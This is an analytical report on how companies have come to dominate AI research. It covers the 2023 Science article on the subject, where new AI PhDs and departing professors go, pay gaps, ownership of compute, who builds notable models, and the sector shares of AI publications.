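# Industry's Growing Dominance of AI Research: Talent, Compute and Publications

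## What did the 2023 Science article claim, and on what evidence?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) takes place mainly in universities ("academia") and companies ("industry"). For decades the two worked side by side. Since about 2012 the balance has moved towards companies, especially a few large technology firms in the United States and China that can pay for the computers and people current methods need. This change affects what AI researchers choose to study and whether anyone outside the companies can check the systems those companies sell.

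*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), a well-known article published in *Science* on 3 March 2023, argued that companies had come to dominate both the inputs of AI research (computing power, data, skilled people) and its outputs (publications, the largest models, records on standard tests). Nur Ahmed was then a postdoctoral researcher and Neil Thompson a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Muntasir Wahed was a doctoral student at Virginia Tech. The article takes up three pages in the journal's Policy Forum, a section for policy commentary, and much of the detail on data and method is in a supplement.

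Ahmed and Wahed, who wrote the *Science* article with a third researcher, had already done a longer empirical study, *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). It covered 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the non-AI conferences to estimate what would have happened at the AI ones without deep learning. By that estimate, the largest technology firms were publishing 44 extra papers a year per AI conference and universities in the world's top 50 were publishing 40 extra, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Elite universities gained along with big companies in the earlier data, so the *Science* article oversimplifies by treating universities as one group.

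### Why deep learning favours the well-equipped

The explanation in both works is deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI. A deep learning system is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure the error, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat this many times. The amount of calculation grows with the number of parameters and examples. Researchers call the computing power needed "compute", and most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

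In 2012 a team using GPUs won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, which surprised most of the field. According to Ahmed and Wahed, researchers had until then mostly used the same general-purpose processors and competed on the quality of their ideas, but afterwards a group with more hardware could beat one with a better idea. They cite an estimate that the compute used in AI doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months after it. DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, spent an estimated $35 million on training the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, while Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90 million.

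Skilled people became scarce for a related reason. Nobody has a good theory of why deep learning works as well as it does, so researchers learn much of the craft through practice. They cannot easily write this know-how down, so anyone who wants it has to hire someone who has it.

Of the inputs they discuss, Ahmed and colleagues offer the least evidence on data. Companies collect it as a by-product of serving customers, and the article's example is WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. This is a poor example because WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, so its owner cannot read them or train a model on them. The general point is probably still right, but the article's main text has no figure for the share of useful training data that companies hold.

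### People, compute and money

The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. These figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends each year to computing departments in the United States and Canada, so they leave out anyone who graduated in Europe or China. Response rates have ranged between 61% and 83% since 2004, according to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*. Its version of the series also leaves out graduates who did not take a job in government, academia or industry, which raises every share slightly.

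Industry's share of AI talent can rise without anyone leaving academia. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, Stanford University's yearly statistical report on AI, shows that the share of new AI PhDs in the same two countries who went into academia fell from 42.1% in 2010 to 23.7% in 2019. Yet the number entering academia stayed roughly level, because universities turned out more PhDs and companies took nearly all of the extra ones. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, attributes the level number largely to universities creating too few posts. In a 2020 survey of 398 doctoral students in AI, 71% were still somewhat or very interested in an academic research career. If that is right, industry is winning the contest for talent largely because universities have too few posts to offer.

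The article's other measure of talent is faculty hiring. The number of AI professors companies hired away from American universities rose eightfold from 2006, growing far faster than computer science research faculty as a whole. The plotted series starts from a very low number and ends in 2018. Metz (2019) reported a University of Rochester count for North America in which 26 AI professors left for industry from 2004 to 2009, and 41 left in 2018. The AI Index counted 33 departures in 2019, down from 42 the year before. CSET found no rising trend in computer science generally. Industry has accounted for between 11% and 18% of the field's faculty departures each year for nearly two decades, and about one in eight new faculty and academic research hires in 2018 and 2019 came from the private sector.

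Still, 41 is a lot for a small profession. CSET estimates that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States can supervise doctoral research in AI, so losing that many would be roughly 4% or 5% a year. The professors who leave are also unusual in how often their work is cited. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, a summary of the Rochester research, reports that papers by departing professors drew 4% of the citations to their universities' AI papers in 2010 and 20% in 2018.

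As evidence on compute, Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021 industry's models for the ImageNet task were on average 29 times bigger than those from universities, measured by number of parameters. Parameter count is a reasonable proxy for compute when models have a similar design and train on similar amounts of data, but a loose one otherwise, because training compute also depends on the number of examples. Many image networks apply the same parameter at hundreds of positions in a picture, so two networks with equal parameter counts can need very different amounts of arithmetic. A few very large models can also raise the average considerably. The factor of 29 is therefore best read as a rough indication that industry's models were much bigger.

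The parameter counts are not direct evidence of a computing shortage, because academics may prefer small models. The article addresses this possibility with data from Canada, where academic demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013 and the platform could meet only 20% of it in recent years. These figures are direct evidence of a shortage, but only in one country.

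The spending comparison is the weakest part of the article. It compares the $1.5 billion that US non-defence agencies allocated to AI in 2021, and the €1 billion that the European Commission planned to spend, with the more than $340 billion that industry "spent" worldwide. Taken at face value, these figures mean that companies outspent the American agencies by about 227 to 1.

The main text gives no source beside the $340 billion figure. It most likely comes from the market-research firm IDC. The press release *IDC Forecasts Companies to Spend Almost $342 Billion on AI Solutions* (TMCnet, 2021) forecasts worldwide revenues of $341.8 billion for 2021 from AI software, hardware and services, which is what customers pay for AI products. IDC (2022) later put the 2021 total at $383.3 billion, with software alone above $340 billion. Its definition was broad and included programs that would still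 work well with the AI removed. Applications in which AI is essential made up only 12.9% of the software market. If IDC is the source, the comparison sets spending on products such as customer-management software with a predictive feature against research grants.

An official US figure allows a fairer comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reports that companies with ten or more employees accounted for $29 billion of AI research and development in the country in 2021, which gives a ratio of about 19 to 1. This figure is also rough. According to a note in the agency's underlying table, *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, more than half of the estimate comes from imputation and reweighting for companies that did not respond. Investment totals are larger, with Stanford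 HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* putting worldwide corporate investment in AI at $176.5 billion in 2021, but about $72 billion of that went on mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a laboratory without necessarily paying for any research. For the European Union, the article itself cites an estimate of 67% private and 33% public, or two to one.

Companies outspend governments on AI, and in the United States by a wide margin, but for research the ratio is probably closer to 20 to 1 than to 200 to 1. This matters because the article compares AI with pharmaceuticals, where companies provide about half of research funding and public or non-profit sources provide the rest. Sales of AI products are not comparable to research funding. Ahmed and Thompson's later Brookings piece, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, omits the $340 billion figure.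 It instead cites Google's spending of about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as the American agencies' allocation for 2021, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

### Papers, models and benchmarks

The share of papers at ten leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Under this definition, a paper with eight authors counts as an industry paper if just one works at a company, and presumably even if that one is a professor with a part-time company job. Ahmed and colleagues report that other definitions give much the same result. Even with this broad definition, 62% of the papers in 2020 had no industry author. Färber (2023) likewise found that academia still produces the vast majority of AI publications, although those with a company author attract significantly more citations.

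The rule can also undercount industry's influence, because a company may fund research without supplying an author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines this kind of influence. Ahmed and Thompson's own work partly illustrates the problem. The disclosures under the Brookings essay list Accenture, Microsoft and IBM among the funders of MIT's FutureTech project, yet a FutureTech paper with only university authors would count as academic.

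The most lopsided figure is industry's share of the ten largest AI models, which rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These percentages are three-year rolling averages, so the change is roughly from three models in thirty to twenty-nine. Size is again measured in parameters, which means the article uses parameter count both as a proxy for compute among the inputs and as a proxy for capability among the outputs. Its justification is that compute predicts performance so well. But "companies have more compute" and "companies build the largest models" are then close to being one finding, and neither is strong evidence that the first caused the second.

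Benchmarks, which are standard tests with public scores, are closer to an independent check. Across 20 of them, covering tasks such as image recognition, translation and robotics, industry alone or with universities held the leading result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. In sentiment analysis, the task of judging the emotional tone of a text, academia led 77% of the time until 2017 and never on its own after 2020. The size of industry's gain depends on the baseline. The Brookings essay starts from 2013 alone, when the industry figure was 26%, and reaches 90% for 2022. Both versions credit joint work to industry, and counting it as academic instead would make the decline of universities look less steep. Either way, by 2020 a university group working without a company rarely held a record.

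### From market share to worry

The article also raises a concern about which topics AI researchers study, and here it relies on other people's work. Companies choose topics that are profitable, and often the public would want those topics studied too. But the article cites a study by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which found that private-sector researchers specialise in deep learning that needs large amounts of data, at the expense of other methods, work on social and ethical implications, and applications in sectors like health. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) later analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations, and found that companies take a large part in conventional AI research but a much smaller one in research on its ethical, social and legal aspects. Companies may not be the only cause of this narrowing. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*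 also traces the loss of variety in AI methods to economies of scale and problems of collective choice, both of which would operate even in a field made up entirely of universities.

In an interview with Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Thompson argues that universities and companies can't divide AI research the way they divide drug research. A university can find a new drug target at reasonable cost, and a company can then run the clinical trials, but a researcher who wants to improve on ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model. The *Science* article places AI in "Pasteur's quadrant", the political scientist Donald Stokes's term for research that advances both basic understanding and practical use, as Louis Pasteur's did. Its example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers at Google Brain invented it in 2017, it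 was a real advance in basic research, and companies were using it in their own models almost immediately. A firm that dominates applied work therefore also gains power over the direction of basic research.

The claim of overlap seems sound. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes academic and commercial interests as long and deeply entangled in AI, whereas other fields have a looser division between basic and applied work. But this is in tension with the Brookings essay, where Ahmed and Thompson write that AI had a typical division of labour for decades and that companies have recently begun to erase it. If the entanglement is old, it cannot by itself explain why the 2010s were different, so the argument has to rely mainly on compute and money. The transformer is also a mixed example, because Google published the design and academics everywhere built on it.

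"The growing influence of industry in AI research" acknowledges that industry's work has benefits. Companies produced PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software in which most university researchers write their models. They also developed specialised chips that make training more efficient. Meta released a large language model, Open Pretrained Transformer, for others to study. Consumers get better products, and machine translation helps international trade. "Industry being able to do AI research better isn't something to vilify," Thompson told Eastwood.

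The article calls for people outside the companies who can act when profit and the public interest conflict. It cites the 2018 work of Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, who documented racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems. The article argues that outsiders can do such work only if they have access to company systems or the resources to build competing ones. Thompson adds that one way to audit a model for fairness is to train another for comparison, but a small university model may be no substitute because some abilities and faults appear only in very large models. Access and compute are separate needs, though, since Buolamwini and Gebru tested products already on sale and did not have to build a rival system.

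The article proposes a remedy for each input: public computing facilities, public datasets (especially ones with no immediate commercial use), and money to keep leading researchers in universities, modeled on the Canada Research Chairs. The goal is enough capability outside industry to audit or monitor company models, or to produce alternatives designed for the public interest. The article explicitly does not call for academia to do a fixed share of AI research. Nearly all its evidence, however, consists of shares and ratios, and a university sector could shrink as a share of the field while becoming better at auditing. The article does not specify how much compute or how many people would be enough to meet its goal.

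## Are AI researchers still leaving universities for companies?

Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada still go to companies, but the share doing so has fallen since 2022. That does not settle whether AI has a "brain drain", because the phrase can refer to where graduates go after a PhD, where all AI researchers work, or how many academics quit in a given year. A growing share of graduates can join universities while professors leave them, so a figure for one group is poor evidence about the other.

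### New PhDs

The figures on new graduates again come from the Taulbee Survey, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They cover AI PhDs from departments in the United States and Canada whose first jobs were in those countries.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 | 70% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
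| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs taking jobs in academia, industry or government grew by 80. Academia accounted for 66 of the increase, industry for 8 and government for 6. This is a change from the 2010s, when companies absorbed nearly all of the growth, but companies did not hire fewer graduates than before.

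Industry's share fell by 12 percentage points while its number stayed flat. Stanford HAI's own summary gets this slightly wrong, saying that the "share" stayed flat and all of the growth went to academia. Elsewhere, the report describes academia's share as "nearly doubling" since 2022, but the number nearly doubled, while the share rose from 22% to 33%. The web version, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), repeats the "flat" wording, so others will probably repeat the mistake.

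The size of the decline depends heavily on where the count starts. The year 2022 was a peak, reached after the number of graduates entering industry jumped by 44% in a single year. Measured from 2021, the drop is from 69% to 65%, which is too small to call a reversal.

The size of the fall also depends on which graduates are counted. The shares in the table leave out those who were self-employed, unemployed or classed as "other". Stanford HAI also publishes a series that includes them, in which industry's share fell from about 71% in 2022 to 62.75% in 2024. Both series are legitimate, but comparing the table's 77% with 62.75% mixes them and gives a fall of 14 points, instead of the 8 or 12 found by using one series throughout.

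Even the wider base leaves out some graduates. The underlying table in *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) lists 545 new AI PhDs. The figures for the United States and Canada include 463 of them, and departments knew what 459 of those were doing. The 62.75% is a share of that 459. Measured against all 545, the 288 who entered industry in the two countries make up 53%. Most of the graduates outside the base of 459 are people the departments had lost track of, and some of them surely work for companies.

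"Academia" in these figures includes temporary research posts. Of the 145 graduates who went there in 2024, 62 became postdocs, 38 got tenure-track jobs, 21 became researchers, 15 took teaching posts and 9 went to other computing departments. Only about 8% of the 459 therefore got tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. The survey records only graduates' first destinations, and a postdoc may later take a faculty job or join a company, so some of academia's gain could be temporary.

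Industry's share of new doctorates can depend heavily on how a survey treats postdocs. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, a federal survey, covers everyone in the field, not only in AI, who earned a doctorate in the United States in 2024 and reported their plans. Among those with a definite job, 63.0% were going to industry, similar to the Taulbee figure. That share excludes postdocs, which NCSES counts separately. Including them lowers industry's share of graduates with definite plans to about 47%.

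The fall since 2022 may reflect a change in which departments answered the survey, because the overall response rate went from 61% in 2022 to 50% in 2024. Departments also gave no specialty for another 545 PhDs in 2024 (the match with the AI total is a coincidence), and some of those people must work on AI. Robotics and computer vision are a separate category, but adding them to the AI count for 2024 keeps industry's share of the three sectors at about 66%.

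The newer edition, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, provides the best check. Its chapter on doctorates, *Doctoral Programs*, follows the same 63 departments and schools every year from 2020 to 2025, so changes in who responds cannot produce the trend. Among their American PhDs in all computing fields whose outcomes were known, 63.1% went to industry in 2022, 60.0% in 2023 and 54.8% in 2024. This supports the idea that graduates did shift towards universities.

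In 2025 industry's share in the same group rose again, to 61.4%, reversing about four-fifths of its earlier fall in one year. Academia's share dropped from 40.1% to 33.1%.

It is unclear whether AI followed. The AI Index series depends on a table of employment by specialty, and the Computing Research Association's *Appendix* to the 2025 edition lists no such table. AI is the largest specialty among new computing doctorates, so it would be a little surprising if AI graduates had moved the other way. However, AI PhDs were more likely than computing PhDs as a whole to join companies in 2024, by 63% to 56% on the same base. Industry's share of new AI PhDs appears to have fallen between 2022 and 2024 and may already have recovered.

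### The whole workforce

Each year's graduates are a small addition to a much larger group of researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. They matched people who had published academic papers to confidential Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings. This works much better than tracking people through their publications alone, because researchers who join a company and stop publishing disappear from publication databases just as they make the move being studied.

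By one count, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Both terms are defined broadly. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and non-profit institutes. An "AI researcher" is anyone who has published at least one paper and whose most common field is AI or a closely related field, including data science and mathematical optimisation. Someone who wrote one paper as a student and now maintains software at a bank would seem to count. This may help explain why industry had 68% of the researchers in 2019 but only about a third of the papers in the same data.

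Industry's share of AI researchers can rise even as the share of new PhDs joining companies falls. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, 680 in companies and 320 in universities. A hundred new PhDs arrive and 65 join companies. If nobody else moves, industry's share slips from 68% to 67.7%. But if 3.4% of the 320 academics also leave for companies that year, it rises to 68.7%. The example ignores retirement and moves back to universities, and the real surveys define AI researchers differently.

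### Academics who leave

Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the yearly share of academic AI researchers who left for jobs outside higher education rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Younger researchers drove the increase. The rate among those under 40 rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Roughly 70% of those who left remained in industry over the next five years.

The 3.4% annual figure includes some PhD students as well as professors. The records cover students who have published and who earn wages as teaching or research assistants, so when one graduates and joins Google, the move is recorded as an exit from academia. The series therefore partly measures the same event as the Taulbee figures, and it stops in 2021, just before the graduate numbers peaked.

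The recent numbers are much lower for professors. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 109 departments and schools reported losing 267 faculty members in 2025. Of these, 105 retired, 101 moved to another academic job and 20 took a non-academic one. Those 20 made up 7.5% of departures, below the 11% to 18% that CSET found for industry over the previous two decades. The survey's respondents employed about 3,600 tenured and tenure-track professors. Even if all 20 came from that group, the yearly loss would be around 0.6%.

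More people moved from industry to universities than the reverse. Departments that reported where their new hires came from counted 55 from industry, or 13%. These hires don't offset the departures one for one, since 15 became teaching professors and most of the others took posts off the tenure track, while some of the 20 people who left may have run large research groups. The survey doesn't record whether they did. It also covers all of computing, so a low overall departure rate could hide a much higher one in AI.

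Universities had fewer professors in 2025. In a fixed group of 89 departments and schools, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in a year, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%, the first time since at least 2020 that all three ranks had shrunk together. Few professors left for companies, so those departures can't explain much of the decline. Companies may still affect hiring, though. Departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they advertised, and the most common explanation for an unfilled post of any kind was that candidates had turned the offer down. Some of those candidates presumably preferred a company and others a different university. Their refusals complicate CSET's earlier finding that the main obstacle was a lack of academic posts.

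None of this contradicts the reports of well-known people leaving. Akcigit and colleagues open with several: Geoffrey Hinton, who sold a start-up to Google in 2013 and moved there from the University of Toronto with two of his students; Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud; and Yann LeCun, who stepped back from full-time academic life at New York University to direct research at Meta. They add a more recent case from their own circle, Douglas Hanley, who gave up a tenured position at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI company. These cases may show the pull of industry on researchers of that standing, but they don't show what share of researchers leave. Ten famous departures in a year could be a record or could be normal. A professor who resigns in 2026 also finished a PhD years ago, so the departure could not show up in the figures for the graduates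 of 2024.

Press coverage tends not to distinguish between these groups. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), which raises the fear of an academic brain drain, reports that 70% of AI-relevant PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023, close to the Taulbee-based share for that year. But the article also counts 4,854 such PhDs in the United States in 2022, over ten times the AI Index's 362 for the United States and Canada. The larger figure includes mathematics and computer science degrees that the government considers relevant to AI. The 70% also describes new graduates, so it does not show whether professors are leaving universities.

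### Pay

Money is the obvious reason to leave. According to Census records, an AI researcher at the threshold of the top 1% of earners in industry made about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. The equivalent academic's pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000 (all figures are in 2015 dollars). The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists in general grew by only 75%.

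The true difference at the top is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised share options and later gains on shares. The figures also end in 2021, before ChatGPT came out and the bidding for researchers that Fortune described in 2025.

Most researchers earn far less than the top 1%, however. Over 2011–2021, men doing AI research earned about $158,000 on average in industry and about $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% in real terms between 2001 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think this is mostly because PhD students and part-time teachers became a larger share of the group.

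AI researchers who moved from a university to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. For scientists of all kinds, the premium was 23%. This comparison is a better guide to what a typical researcher gains by leaving than million-dollar offers are.

Some academics work for companies without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of income from second jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the records miss consulting fees. The increase is modest, but it means that all of these studies count some people as academics who also work for companies.

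Researchers who leave universities are also going to different kinds of firms. After 2017, more researchers under 40 moved to "incumbents", firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the 2017 transformer design, which favored firms that already had data and computing power. That may well be right, but the age limit could have distorted the timing. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so its recruits could have started counting as moves to an incumbent just as the rate rose. Meta, founded in 2004, would have been too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the data. The general finding that large firms attract AI talent is plausible, but the sudden break in 2017 is more doubtful.

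### What happens to a researcher's work

Where researchers work matters to everyone else largely because those who join companies do not carry on publishing as before. Akcigit and colleagues tracked academics who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018, from three years before the move to three years after. They compared those who went to industry with those who moved to another university, matching them on age, field and year. Using only people who changed jobs is sensible, because people who move are likely to differ from people who stay.

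Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group, after accounting for differences between the groups before the move. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a very low level. The chance of obtaining any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points, so most movers published less and patented nothing.

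The two groups were on similar paths before they changed jobs, which is some evidence that moving to industry caused the gap in publishing. But people who had already lost interest in publishing may have been the ones who chose industry. Part of the gap may also come from academics publishing more, since young researchers who have just moved to a new university often need papers to get tenure. And because "industry" covers every kind of employer outside higher education, the 65% figure averages people in research laboratories with people who no longer do research, so it can't be applied directly to someone joining Google DeepMind.

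Researchers who move to industry may also write different kinds of papers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, less novel and less disruptive their papers became. A paper scores as highly disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work instead of extending it.

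A general decline in AI research is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most fields show falling disruptiveness over time, but Wu and colleagues list AI papers after 2014 as an exception, based on a study by Tang and colleagues. The result on citations seems to conflict with Färber's finding that papers with a company author are cited more. Both can be true if companies recruit people whose work was already highly cited and whose citations then fall somewhat from that high level, which would fit the Rochester evidence on departing professors. Companies also decide which results their staff may publish, and they have good reason to withhold those that would help competitors most. Published papers therefore can't show whether movers are doing less original work or doing original work that stays inside the company.

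## How far does industry lead in compute, models and publications?

Companies build nearly all of the most prominent AI models and own most of the computers that can train them, but universities still produce about six times as many AI publications as companies do, by the broadest count.

### Models

Companies alone built 87 of the 95 "notable" models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025. Industry and academia built five together, universities built one, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42.

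Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI has listed because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count. It probably favours companies, because setting a performance record usually takes a lot of compute. University groups are more likely to qualify through citations, but these take years to build up, and Stanford HAI copied the list on 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the end of 2025. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the academic count for 2025 may well rise, though it would have to rise enormously to change industry's lead much.

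The count of one also understates what universities contributed. Tsinghua University is credited on four of the 95 models, so at least three of those were joint work.

Ahmed and colleagues measured industry's lead using the ten largest models, ranked by parameters. Nobody can properly repeat that ranking for 2025, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their biggest models. Size has also become a poorer guide to ability. Stanford HAI says Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable on several tests to those of xAI's Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion parameters. That description is generous, because Stanford HAI's own chart for a 2025 high-school mathematics competition has Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%, which means the smaller model got about three times as many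 answers wrong. Olmo 3's score is still respectable, given that the Allen Institute has a tiny fraction of xAI's hardware.

### Who owns the computers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 machines that could support large-scale training. Company-owned machines' share of the total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share from machines owned by governments or universities fell from about 60% to 15%.

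In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with hardware worth about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips and cost about $7 billion. In May 2025 the largest known public-sector machine, the US government's El Capitan, had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*.

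The data set covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so one big machine can change the shares noticeably. Governments are much more open about their computers than companies are, so the missing machines are mostly private and the true company share is probably above 80%.

Using chip sales instead of known machines, Epoch AI more recently estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The 71% covers only these five firms, and other companies, including Chinese ones, own much of the remainder, so it does not show that industry's share has fallen from 80%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of chips under "Other", so it gives no direct update on the public share.

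Chip ownership is an imperfect measure of who has computing power for research. Universities can rent time on company machines, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google and Meta run many of their chips for advertising and recommendations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used in December 2025. The median estimates, in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia GPU, range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million for OpenAI and total about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s was operating worldwide, which would put these developers' share at a little under 40%.

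That figure also includes chips used to serve customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. At that split, half of its December capacity, or around 870,000 H100-equivalents, would be for research and development.

### What academics have to work with

A 2024 survey cited in Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer don't give the number of respondents or explain how they were recruited, so the figures are only indicative. A figure for the typical researcher also doesn't show how unequal universities are. Allen and Taufer report that among 57 American computing departments and schools, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million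 in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people then adapt to many tasks. Most of the papers had been accepted at one of eight leading conferences. The median accepted paper that reported its hardware also used four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few projects used far more.

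More surprisingly, they found no strong link between the amount of compute and whether the senior author worked in a university or a company. The compute gap is still real, but it shows up at the top of the range, where industry dominates. Only 13% of the papers were about pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and those papers reported significantly more GPUs. Nearly half studied models already in use, which takes far less hardware, and a company scientist writing that sort of paper needs about as many GPUs as a professor does. The largest company training runs may never appear in a conference paper.

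The data are also incomplete. Hao and colleagues could extract a GPU count from only 16.5% of the papers, partly because they relied on a small language model to read them. In a check on 312 papers, human readers found GPU counts in 172 and the model found them in 116. Authors also under-report their GPU use. Where a published figure could be compared with the author's own answer, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out.

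Papers that used more compute tended to attract more citations. Total processing power predicted citations better than the number of GPUs, which was only modestly related to them. This correlation may not be causal, because well-equipped groups also have famous names and large networks, either of which could bring in citations. A later study of language-processing conferences has its conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

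### Papers

Companies produced 11.5% of AI publications worldwide in 2024, academia 68.1% and government institutions 12.4%, according to Stanford HAI. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports that over 45% of papers at academic AI conferences involve someone from industry. The 11.5% and 45% figures can both be right because they cover different sets of papers and use different definitions of an industry paper.

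Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 English-language publications, of which about 62,000 are conference papers. The rest are mainly journal articles and preprints, many of them from universities that rarely get a paper into a leading conference. Miserocchi and colleagues look only at conferences, where companies concentrate their efforts.

The counting rule matters at least as much. Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, of which 55 have only academic authors, 35 have authors of both kinds and 10 have only company authors. Industry was involved in 45% of the papers and academia in 90%. Stanford HAI's shares add up to 100%, so a joint paper cannot count in full for both sides. In a middle case, Hao and colleagues studied papers from leading conferences on a topic that companies care about intensely, but classified each paper by its senior author alone, and found that industry's share was 22%.

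| Source | Papers counted | What makes a paper "industry" | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | All AI publications in computer science, 2024 | Sector of the authors' institutions | 11.5% |
| Hao and colleagues | Foundation-model papers, eight conferences, 2022–2024 | Senior author at a company | 22% |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | AI conference papers, data up to 2023 | Any author from industry | Over 45% |

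Companies probably take part in nearly half of the papers at leading conferences and lead perhaps a quarter of them. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found a similar pattern in a sample of about 9,000 papers with published code. Purely academic studies were the largest group, and company researchers mostly appeared in mixed teams.

Stanford HAI's 11.5% figure leaves out publications whose authors' affiliations are unknown. It may leave out many, since in 2024 Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of AI publications, usually because the affiliations were unknown. Industry's share was higher in the United States, at about 24.5%, or roughly twice the world figure.

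### Are companies publishing less?

Companies are writing fewer of the most cited AI papers without university co-authors. Such papers fell from 19 of the year's 100 most cited AI publications in 2022 to six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which counts collaborations between industry and academia separately. Companies still appear on the list, with Google named on seven of the top 100 papers in 2024 and Microsoft on five. The 2024 ranking may change as citations accumulate.

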